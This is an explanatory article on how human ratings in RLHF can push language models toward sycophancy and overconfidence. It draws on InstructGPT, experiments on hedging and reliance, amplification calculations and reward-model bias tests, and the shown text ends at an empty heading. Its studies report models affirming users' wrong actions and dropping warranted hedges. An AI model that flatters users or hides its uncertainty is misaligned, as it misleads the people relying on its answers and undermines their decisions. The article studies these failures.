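# How user ratings can train language models to encourage reliance

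## How do ratings train a language model, and what is reliance?

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on people's judgements of their answers. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people comparing answers. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether 70 minutes is enough to change planes at a particular airport, and it shows her two answers side by side. One reads, "Yes, 70 minutes is plenty. The minimum connection time there is 30 minutes." The other reads, "It may be enough. I think the minimum is about 50 minutes, but that only applies if both flights are on one ticket, so check your booking before you pay." She clicks on the first because it is shorter, settles the matter and leaves her nothing to do.

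The company now has a record of her question, the answer she preferred and the one she passed over, but not of whether 30 minutes is the right figure or whether she caught her second flight. A model trained on many such clicks might learn to give answers that travellers choose and rely on, without becoming more accurate about airports.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The classic account of RLHF for chatbots is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It describes how the team turned GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed requests. The team used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts (the text that users type in).

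The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. Each ranking produced between six and 36 pairs of answers, with one answer ranked above the other in each pair. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the reward model so that the gap between two answers' numbers matches the odds that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other.

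In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. At this stage, the reward model replaces the contractors and applies whatever preferences it learned from them. The team could then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

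A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model trained to maximise its score without restraint can end up producing answers that score well but that no contractor would have liked. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew as the model's word-by-word probabilities drifted away from those of the version that had only imitated the examples (this drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Engineers set the penalty's strength in advance. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a large setting keeps the model near its starting point, while a small one lets it change more to increase its reward. The penalty limits how far the model moves, and so how much a slight preference in the ratings can grow, but if raters lean towards confident wording, the model still moves in that direction.

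*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the human preference pairs that would otherwise train the reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the starting model still serves as the reference that limits how far the trained model drifts.

The InstructGPT results count against any simple claim that training on ratings corrupts a model. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. InstructGPT was also more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt,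 it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues did complain that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, which is the opposite of what the traveller's click would train a model to do.

During training, the team put helpfulness to the user first when its aims conflicted. In the final evaluation, it asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because "this is what we really care about". The team therefore knew that the training target differed from its goal. The contractors also agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Because single comparisons are that noisy, the reward model learns the average tendency of many judgements, which can come from a shared taste for a certain tone as easily as from shared knowledge of the facts.

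### Annotators, users and clicks

The InstructGPT contractors were annotators, people paid to judge answers, with written instructions and some training. For the most part, they had not written the prompts themselves. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that a contractor who sees only the prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted. But a contractor also has less of a stake in the answer than the writer does. Lambert mentions that the field has not settled whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the replies. The concern is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, an annotator who judges a reply to somebody else's business plan has no personal reason to enjoy praise for the plan.

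Users who give feedback know what they wanted, and they may find out later whether the advice worked, but nobody pays them to check anything before they click. Some of this feedback is explicit. Chatbots show two answers and ask for a choice, as in the traveller's case, or put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a single answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) disclosed that the company had added a reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs data to an update that it withdrew days later. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that chats users report through thumbs and feedback buttons may go into training.

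Lambert notes that some companies use side-by-side choices only to compare models, not to train them. This still influences which model users get, though it is a weaker influence than training. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users before release and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A company that releases the candidate its test users like best is selecting for approval, even if it never uses their ratings to train a reward model.

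Usage patterns are a looser kind of signal, which analysts infer from behaviour without asking people for their opinions. Lambert's examples are spending time on a page, closing a tab and repeating a question. Continued use matters most for reliance, but it is hard to interpret. A person who comes back every day may have found the advice sound, but she may also have stopped doing the task herself or never have discovered the mistakes. Lambert lists the careless use of such proxies among the ways the theory behind RLHF departs from practice.

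### Approval, correctness and decision quality

Suppose the airport publishes a minimum connection time of 60 minutes for passengers with both flights on one ticket. The traveller is about to buy two separate tickets, so she will have to collect her suitcase and check in again, and 70 minutes will not be enough. A third possible answer, besides the two she saw, is "Yes. The minimum connection time there is 60 minutes."

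Her approval, meaning her favourable judgement when she gives it, goes to the answer with the 30-minute figure. Correctness is agreement with an independent standard, and the third answer is the most correct by the airport's published figure, but following it would still make her miss her flight. Decision quality is how good her final choice turns out to be. The hedged answer leads to the best decision, even though its figure is off by ten minutes, because it prompts her to check her booking, notice the two tickets and pick a later connection.

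The example is contrived so that each measure picks a different winner. In ordinary use the measures often agree, since people spot many errors and dislike them. But basic RLHF collects only approval of one answer relative to another. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" answer in a pair is often not correct, only preferred to the alternative, and that a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. Both figures in the traveller's original pair were wrong, yet her click would have counted as usable data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude conversations, also observes that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so a model trained on them may fail to serve its users' long-term interests.

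### Reliance and overreliance

Reliance means acting on an AI's output in place of one's own judgement or checking. If the traveller pays for her tickets straight after reading the chatbot's first answer, she has relied on it. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), IBM's catalogue of AI risks, defines reliance by how much a person trusts a model's output and potentially acts on it, which combines an attitude with an action. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates the two, which is more practical. Trust guides the intention to rely, but people also rely on a system to save time or effort. Someone in a hurry may therefore act on an answer she only half believes, and a questionnaire about trust would not detect that reliance.

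Overreliance most simply means following an AI when it is wrong. Many researchers also include letting the AI make a decision that the person should have made. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Ibrahim and colleagues describe lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, all generated by a language model. They also distinguish overreliance, which is a failure in a single instance, from overdependence, which is a lasting habit of letting the system do what the person could do themselves, and either can occur without the other.

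Reliance is not a mistake in itself. Suppose a system answers 98 questions in 100 correctly, and a user would get 80 right on her own. Unless she can tell which answers are wrong, she does best to follow the system every time, even though she will then accept two wrong answers. A researcher who counted only her overreliance would record those two failures and no benefit. The opposite failure, underreliance, is ignoring correct advice. If she always used her own judgement instead, she would get 18 more questions wrong. Checking answers also takes time, which for a small question can matter more than avoiding an occasional error.

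Calculators are the standard example of sensible reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues grant that losing some speed at mental arithmetic is no great worry, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and the stakes are usually low. They think language models are different because the models are not yet reliably correct across the many things people ask of them, and because the skills at risk include the critical thinking that users need to notice errors. The first reason weakens as models improve, but their unevenness may be harder to fix. A chatbot can be excellent on one topic and poor on the next in the same fluent prose, so an average of 98 in 100 is little help to the traveller with one question about one airport. If hedges appeared mainly where the model was likely to be wrong, they would show her which answers to check. But if raters mark hedges down wherever they appear,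 training removes the useful ones along with the useless.

### Ratings among other training signals

The InstructGPT method dates from 2022, and ratings now play a smaller role in training than they did then. Lambert's textbook, revised in September 2026, describes RLHF as one part of a longer sequence of training stages.

The largest addition is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes a piece of code, and the reward depends on whether the result matches the answer key or passes the tests, not on anyone's approval. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through a long stage of this training, followed by a final round that mixed checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Combining the two makes sense because most advice about careers, relationships or how to word an email has no answer key, so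 the reward still has to come from somebody's judgement.

Increasingly, an AI judges the answers instead of a person. In constitutional AI, a language model replaces human comparisons by picking which of two answers better fits a written principle. In a newer variant, a model writes a rubric for each prompt, which is a checklist of weighted criteria, and then grades the answers against it. AI judges are cheap and consistent, but they can be biased. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while AI preference data has little noise and more bias. He also reports findings that AI judges favour their own answers over those of other models.

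Written specifications of how a model should behave guide the judges. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that Claude models simulate chat sessions to which its guidelines apply. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) names the constitution's values as the goal of the later training stages and says that the data may include user feedback. OpenAI has described a similar mixture, with reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its own written specification, and for whether users like them.

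So human ratings are one signal among several, but still an important one. Sharma and colleagues, a team that included two Anthropic researchers, write that human feedback still plays a central role in these later stages, and Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. OpenAI says that the relative weighting of its signals shapes the finished model, but gives no figures, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. An outsider who finds a current chatbot overconfident therefore cannot tell from its behaviour alone how much of the overconfidence came from ratings.

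## Do people prefer confident answers that ask little of them?

Ratings can make a model overconfident only if the people who give them already prefer confident answers. The traveller may have clicked on "Yes, 70 minutes is plenty" for at least three reasons: she wanted to avoid checking her booking, she liked the confident tone, or she already wanted that connection and welcomed a yes. Her click looks the same in each case, but the effect on a model would differ. It might respectively stop asking users to check things, drop its hedges, or favour whatever answer the user seems to want. Researchers have studied these preferences separately by changing one feature of the help and measuring how people respond.

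### Effort

The main experiment on effort, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), predates today's chatbots. It tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that make people think before accepting a suggestion. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" stop doctors from settling on the first diagnosis that fits. The team suspected that people seldom examine each of an AI's suggestions and instead follow it or not based on their general opinion of it, so that explaining each suggestion does little to expose the bad ones. They also expected people to dislike being made to think, citing classroom research in which students preferred passive teaching and thought they learned more from it, but learned more from active exercises.

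Participants looked at photographs of meals and, for each one, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions, and the team designed it to misread a quarter of the photographs. In those cases it missed the main source of carbohydrates, such as rice, and suggested replacing an ingredient already low in carbohydrates.

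Two versions of the interface immediately showed the AI's suggestion and a short explanation. One of them also gave the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. Three other versions used forcing. One required participants to click a button to see the suggestion, another had them make their own choice first and then revise it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. A sixth version had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person used two randomly chosen versions and rated each one afterwards.

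| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main carbohydrate source, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice of source when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system frequently (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

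Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% when participants chose the carbohydrate source, but it did not improve their performance overall. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that forcing also made people doubt some good suggestions. When the AI was right, participants found the source about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with about 72% when they saw the suggestion at once. Even with forcing, people did far worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

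Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The averages support this only weakly, because the gaps in trust and willingness to use the system were under 0.2 points on a five-point scale and neither was statistically significant. Participants did find the forcing designs more complex, though no more difficult.

The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. People who trusted the AI and liked the system more did worse on the questions where the AI was wrong. They may have disliked having to think, or they may have rated the AI highly because they didn't notice its mistakes. Both explanations are a problem for anyone who trains on ratings, but only the first involves a preference for low effort.

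Unexpectedly, the clearest dislike of forcing came from people who enjoy effortful thinking. The team had measured this personality trait, called need for cognition, and split participants at the median. In the higher half, forcing lowered trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44. Neither rating changed significantly in the lower half. But forcing also helped the higher half more, reducing their overreliance from 77% to 57%. The lower half's drop from 50% to 37% was not statistically significant.

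So the people who rated forcing lower were the ones it helped most. These differences are small and were found within halves of a modest sample, so they need repeating. Still, they do not fit the idea that forcing is unpopular because users are lazy. People who like to think may resent an interface that tells them when to do it, and a 30-second wait is annoying whether or not they spend it thinking.

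Participants liked working without AI least and found it hardest, which is the clearest evidence that people prefer less effort. But the AI also improved their overall performance, so they had a good reason to want it besides saving effort.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on the longer tasks that people now give to language models. Their 214 online participants reviewed a plan and a draft, both prepared in advance with GPT-4o, for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

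According to the abstract, the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively, but the detailed results are less clear. People who did that exercise accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who did the what-if exercise, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. When the team adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions exercise was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no exercise (odds ratio 0.45). The experiment therefore does not establish that either exercise reduces overreliance.

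Participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues found the double exercise more mentally demanding than the assumptions exercise alone, but rated it more helpful than either single exercise. The researchers also interviewed 12 other people who had tried both single exercises and the plain button. Seven called the plain button the least useful, and ten wanted one or both exercises in their everyday tools.

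That finding is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of effort, although the setting favoured the exercises. The researchers paid people to review drafts, offered a bonus for good feedback and asked which exercises supported critical thinking. An office worker in a hurry to send a report might be less willing to answer questions first.

### Confidence

People's reliance on a model depends heavily on how sure it sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. But the gap between the highest and lowest rates is much too large to be due to chance.

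In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to estimate how likely it was that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions were right. The team compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer, which users do not normally see.

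In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations. To measure how well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones, the team calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78%, but the participants scored only 59% to 60%. The explanations left out most of the information about errors that the models' probabilities contained.

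The second experiment varied the certainty expressed in the answers ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and their length (a long explanation, a short one or a single sentence with no explanation). Participants' estimates rose with each step in stated certainty. They also rose with length, even though longer explanations did not help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This result does not fit easily with the theory that people simply want the answer that takes the least effort. Long explanations take longer to read, but they may persuade readers that they need not do any work of their own.

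Steyvers and colleagues simulated accurate hedging by keeping only the cases in which a model's wording matched its internal confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and they were better at spotting likely errors. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, however, because most of them knew too little about the subjects to use the warning. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%.

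Hedging did improve decisions in one experiment. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When its responses included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, but their answers were more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that they had accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but...", had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. The improvement is compatible with Steyvers and colleagues' findings, because rejecting a wrong answer only helps someone who can come up with a better one.

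A person can think a hedged answer is less likely to be right, and rely on it less, yet still approve of it because she appreciates the warning. But if she has to choose between two answers and can't check either, she can reasonably pick the more confident one, because confidence makes an answer seem more likely to be right. Confidence is a useful sign among people who know their subject and admit when they don't know something, but it stops being useful when a model sounds equally sure of everything.

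Gaertig and Simmons (2018) studied approval more directly in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, although their advisers were human. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events, made forecasts, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They rated confident advisers more favourably than advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not give lower ratings to advisers who gave a range of outcomes, stated a numerical probability or called one event "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice.

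This suggests that people object more to advisers who seem unsure of themselves than to uncertainty in the advice. It fits Kim and colleagues' finding that first-person hedges had the stronger effect. It also fits the meal experiment, in which adding the AI's percentage confidence to its suggestions did not significantly lower people's trust in the AI or their willingness to use it.

The forecasting results carry over to chatbots only to a limited extent. People don't expect an adviser to know the result of a future event, so giving a range or a probability can look like expertise. But an airport's minimum connection time is a fact that somebody could look up, so a chatbot that gives a range might just look ignorant.

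The hedged answer that the traveller rejected contained both kinds of caution. "I think the minimum is about 50 minutes" expresses self-doubt, while "that only applies if both flights are on one ticket" is information about her trip. If she is like Gaertig and Simmons's participants, a model could drop "I think" and keep the condition about the tickets without losing much of her approval. That would work in training only if the raters, including paid annotators, also distinguish between the two kinds of caution.

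### Agreement

The evidence on agreement is the most direct, because the researchers collected ratings of the responses. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used about 3,000 requests for personal advice and about 6,600 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, including only posts where the community decided that they had.

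The article published in *Science* in March 2026 reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did; the team's 2025 preprint gave 50%. The figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts is zero by construction, which makes a ratio impossible. On those posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, the rate covers only responses that clearly took a side, and many did not. The median model took a side on 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. The team ran the tests between March and August 2025, so the figures describe an earlier generation of models.

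Frequent agreement does not show that users like it, so Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum in which the community had judged the poster wrong but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the community. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

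In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The team instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite. The table gives the estimated effect of the model agreeing rather than disagreeing, in points on a seven-point scale.

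| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

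People preferred the agreeable replies in all three experiments and trusted the source of those replies more. Neither a warm tone nor the supposed author changed the effect on people's view of the dispute, although participants gave higher ratings to replies they thought a person had written. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received disagreeing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones.

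The imagined disputes come closest to showing that people prefer agreement to correctness. Family quarrels have no definitive right answer, but the community's verdict is a rough independent standard, and participants gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this standard reflects the norms of one online community, although they got similar results with other judges. The live chats had no such standard. Some participants may have been in the right, and the disagreeing model would still have told them they were wrong.

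A more serious limitation is that the experiments had no neutral reply. They compared approval with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism rather than a fondness for praise. The team had considered neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval. The distinction matters less for training, since a reward model learns only that one answer beat another. It matters more for what a company could do about the problem. If people mainly dislike condemnation, a model could question users' accounts tactfully and keep much of their approval, but these experiments didn't test that.

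The participants were also all in the United States. They stated their intentions after a single exchange, and nobody observed whether they came back. Thumbs-up rates from ordinary conversations on Claude.ai are closer to what a company would train on.

Participants did not seem to recognise sycophancy. They often described the agreeable model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the preprint, people who had talked to the disagreeing model made such remarks about as often. In the second experiment, participants who considered the adviser more objective were more strongly influenced by its agreement. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people might like sycophantic models less if they could see the sycophancy, just as they lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere.

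### When the preferences weaken

The evidence for an effect on ratings is strongest for agreement, which raised people's judgements of quality in three experiments, including one about their own lives. None of the personal traits that Cheng and colleagues measured significantly changed its effect on how people rated the AI. This effect was smaller in the live chats than in the imagined disputes, but there is no evidence yet that it disappears under any condition.

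Confidence has a large effect on what people believe and whether they rely on it. Its effect on approval depends more on the wording. Advisers lose less approval for expressing uncertainty, or none, when they present it as a fact about the world, at least where people already expect the matter to be uncertain. The evidence that people prefer low effort is the weakest. The average difference in the meal experiment was small enough to be due to chance, and Ghosh and colleagues' participants gave their best ratings to the most demanding option. People may judge an effortful design fairly when they can see what the effort is for.

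People who prefer easier help do not necessarily prefer worse help. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave programmers coding tasks and help from language models of varying ability. Models that did better on standard coding tests generally made the programmers more productive, but the programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance. A company that chose between those models by programmers' preferences would not reliably pick the worst, but it would learn little about which one helped them finish their work.

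## How does a small preference for certainty become a large one in training?

If 55 travellers in 100 choose an answer without a hedge, standard training on their clicks pushes a model to leave the hedge out much more than 55% of the time. This is because the model is rewarded for writing whichever answer scores higher, not for matching the mix of opinions among the raters.

### From 55% to 98%

Reward models usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry rule, a statistical formula from 1952:

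P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The scores of the two answers are r_A and r_B, and the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts the gap r_A − r_B into the probability that raters choose A. At a gap of 0, raters are equally likely to choose either answer, and at a gap of 1, they choose A about 73% of the time.

Suppose a company shows its raters two answers about the airport that are identical except that one begins with "I think". The raters choose the version without the hedge 55% of the time. The two scores must differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, for the rule to reproduce that figure.

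The language model then trains to raise its score while paying the penalty for drifting from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, build their analysis on the exact solution to this problem:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, π*(y|x) is the probability after ideal training, and β is the strength of the penalty. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.) Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

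For the two airport answers, training multiplies the odds of the unhedged version by exp(0.20/β), which is the raters' odds (55/45) raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, that is the tenth power. If the starting model wrote both versions equally often, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model leaves out the hedge 88% of the time. At β = 0.05, the odds are about 55 to 1, and it leaves out the hedge 98% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model would omit the hedge for different raters and penalties.

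| Raters choosing the unhedged version | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The value of β means little on its own, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that with no penalty, even a 51% majority would lead the model to write only the majority's version. This follows from maximizing reward, just as a shop with room for one kind of bread pleases the most customers by stocking the kind that 51% of them prefer. According to the paper, the imbalance would remain even if the reward model represented human preferences perfectly.

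The paper proposes replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the ideal model matches its raters' proportions. In its experiment with Llama-2-7B, a small open model, this reduced the mismatch by about 29%. Matching would bring the 98% back down to 55%, but it would not help the traveller much, because if the model hedged 45% of its answers at random, she still wouldn't know which ones to check.

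### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the gap exactly, that training reaches the optimum, and that the two answers differ in no other way. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, so they may underestimate or overestimate the gap. Companies may also stop training early, which would leave the model below 88%.

The result also depends on how often the original model omitted the hedge. The same training at β = 0.1 would raise a rate of 10% to 45%, but a rate of 1% to only 7%.

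The least realistic assumption is that the answers differ only in how certain they sound. They also vary in accuracy, and raters who can spot an error usually care about it. Suppose raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 75% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.10. If the gaps simply add up, a hedged correct answer would still score 0.90 above an unhedged wrong one, and at β = 0.1 training would multiply its odds by nearly 8,000. Training therefore amplifies the preference for correct answers much more than the preference for certainty. The risk lies in questions like the traveller's, where raters cannot tell which figure is right and can judge only the wording.

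A company can produce a similar effect without changing the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes several answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If each of four drafts has a 50% chance of containing the hedge, at least one will lack it 94% of the time. If the drafts don't otherwise differ, the user will then see one without the hedge, even if its score is only slightly higher.

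Shapira and colleagues used this method to test whether selection amplifies whatever the reward favours. They studied agreement, not hedging, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they collected 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Selecting from more drafts made the model agree with the mistake more often on those prompts and correct it more often on the others.

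### What annotators and reward models do with hedges

The example's 55% is hypothetical, but annotators' actual preferences may be close to it. *Relying on the Unreliable* searched four sets of comparisons used to train an open reward model from OpenAssistant, looking for hedges and for emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. When annotators compared a hedged text with a plain one, they chose the hedged text 9% less often, which may mean a split of about 54.5% to 45.5%.

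However, annotators chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones, and emphatic phrases were slightly more common in rejected texts. Annotators seem only to have liked hedges less, perhaps because hedged answers were worse in other ways.

The researchers then had the OpenAssistant reward model score replies to questions about capital cities, using 30 common phrasings. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the gap of 5.9 between plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. This preference is far stronger than any in the annotators' choices, even before reinforcement learning.

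The two results are not directly comparable, because a hedge makes up a much larger part of a reply that only names a city than of the longer texts that annotators usually judge. But they suggest that a reward model can exaggerate a preference before the language model starts to train on it. A model that learns to write plain statements will also sound confident enough for users to rely on it, because users in the same study relied on plain statements about 90% of the time.

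The same study found a matching change in language models. When researchers asked early versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 to state how certain they were, the versions without RLHF used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while those with RLHF did the opposite. Ratings could still be the cause, even though annotators showed little liking for emphatic phrases. The prompts asked for some expression of certainty, so a model that had learned to avoid hedges would have been left mostly with emphatic phrases.

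But RLHF versions differ from their predecessors in other ways besides exposure to ratings, and other kinds of training can also discourage models from admitting doubt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a test of 11 frontier models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science. The models were told the penalty for a wrong answer and allowed to abstain, but they almost never did, even when the penalty was 100 times the lowest one. These models were trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers, so ratings may have had little to do with the result.

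In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence alone affects reward models' scores. They took answers from a standard test set and added a line stating the writer's confidence, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of an answer differed only in this line, reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether people had preferred or rejected the original answer. When the researchers gave the preferred answers low confidence and the rejected ones high confidence, the reward models ranked many more of the rejected answers first.

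### When a hedge deserves a lower score

A hedge sometimes deserves a low score. If the airport's minimum is 60 minutes, "It's 60 minutes" is a better answer than "I'm not sure, but it may be 60 minutes", because the hedge leads the traveller to check a figure that was right. A model could also exploit a reward that never penalised hedges by qualifying every statement so that it was never clearly wrong.

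*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images and penalizes captions with too many uncertain phrases. Each caption can include some without penalty, and longer captions can include more. Each uncertain phrase beyond that limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases reduce it by nearly 40%.

A fair test therefore needs to allow some penalty. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose that a reward model capable of answering a question should rank the possible replies in this order, with ties allowed:

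1. correct and plain
2. correct but hedged
3. wrong but hedged
4. wrong and plain

A reward model can score an unhedged correct answer above a hedged correct one and still pass the test. It fails if it scores a wrong answer above a hedged correct one, because it is rewarding confidence more than correctness. It also fails if it scores an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, because the hedge was a useful warning.

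Fein and colleagues ran this test on five open reward models, using multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured how often each reward model scored the correct answer above an incorrect one. Then they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the correct answer and measured again. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average.

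Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, built on Llama, led a public leaderboard at the time. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 46% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher only 2% of the time. It scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could answer the question itself, and 98.6% when it could not. A fair penalty for hedging would have been much smaller in the second case, because a reward model that can't answer the question has less basis for penalizing doubt.

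One exception was a reward model from AllenAI, which scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones 63% of the time on one set of questions. The OpenAssistant model from the earlier study was also among the five and had the smallest fall in accuracy, at 9.4 points, but its accuracy on these questions was already close to chance, so it had little room to fall.

### Correcting the reward model

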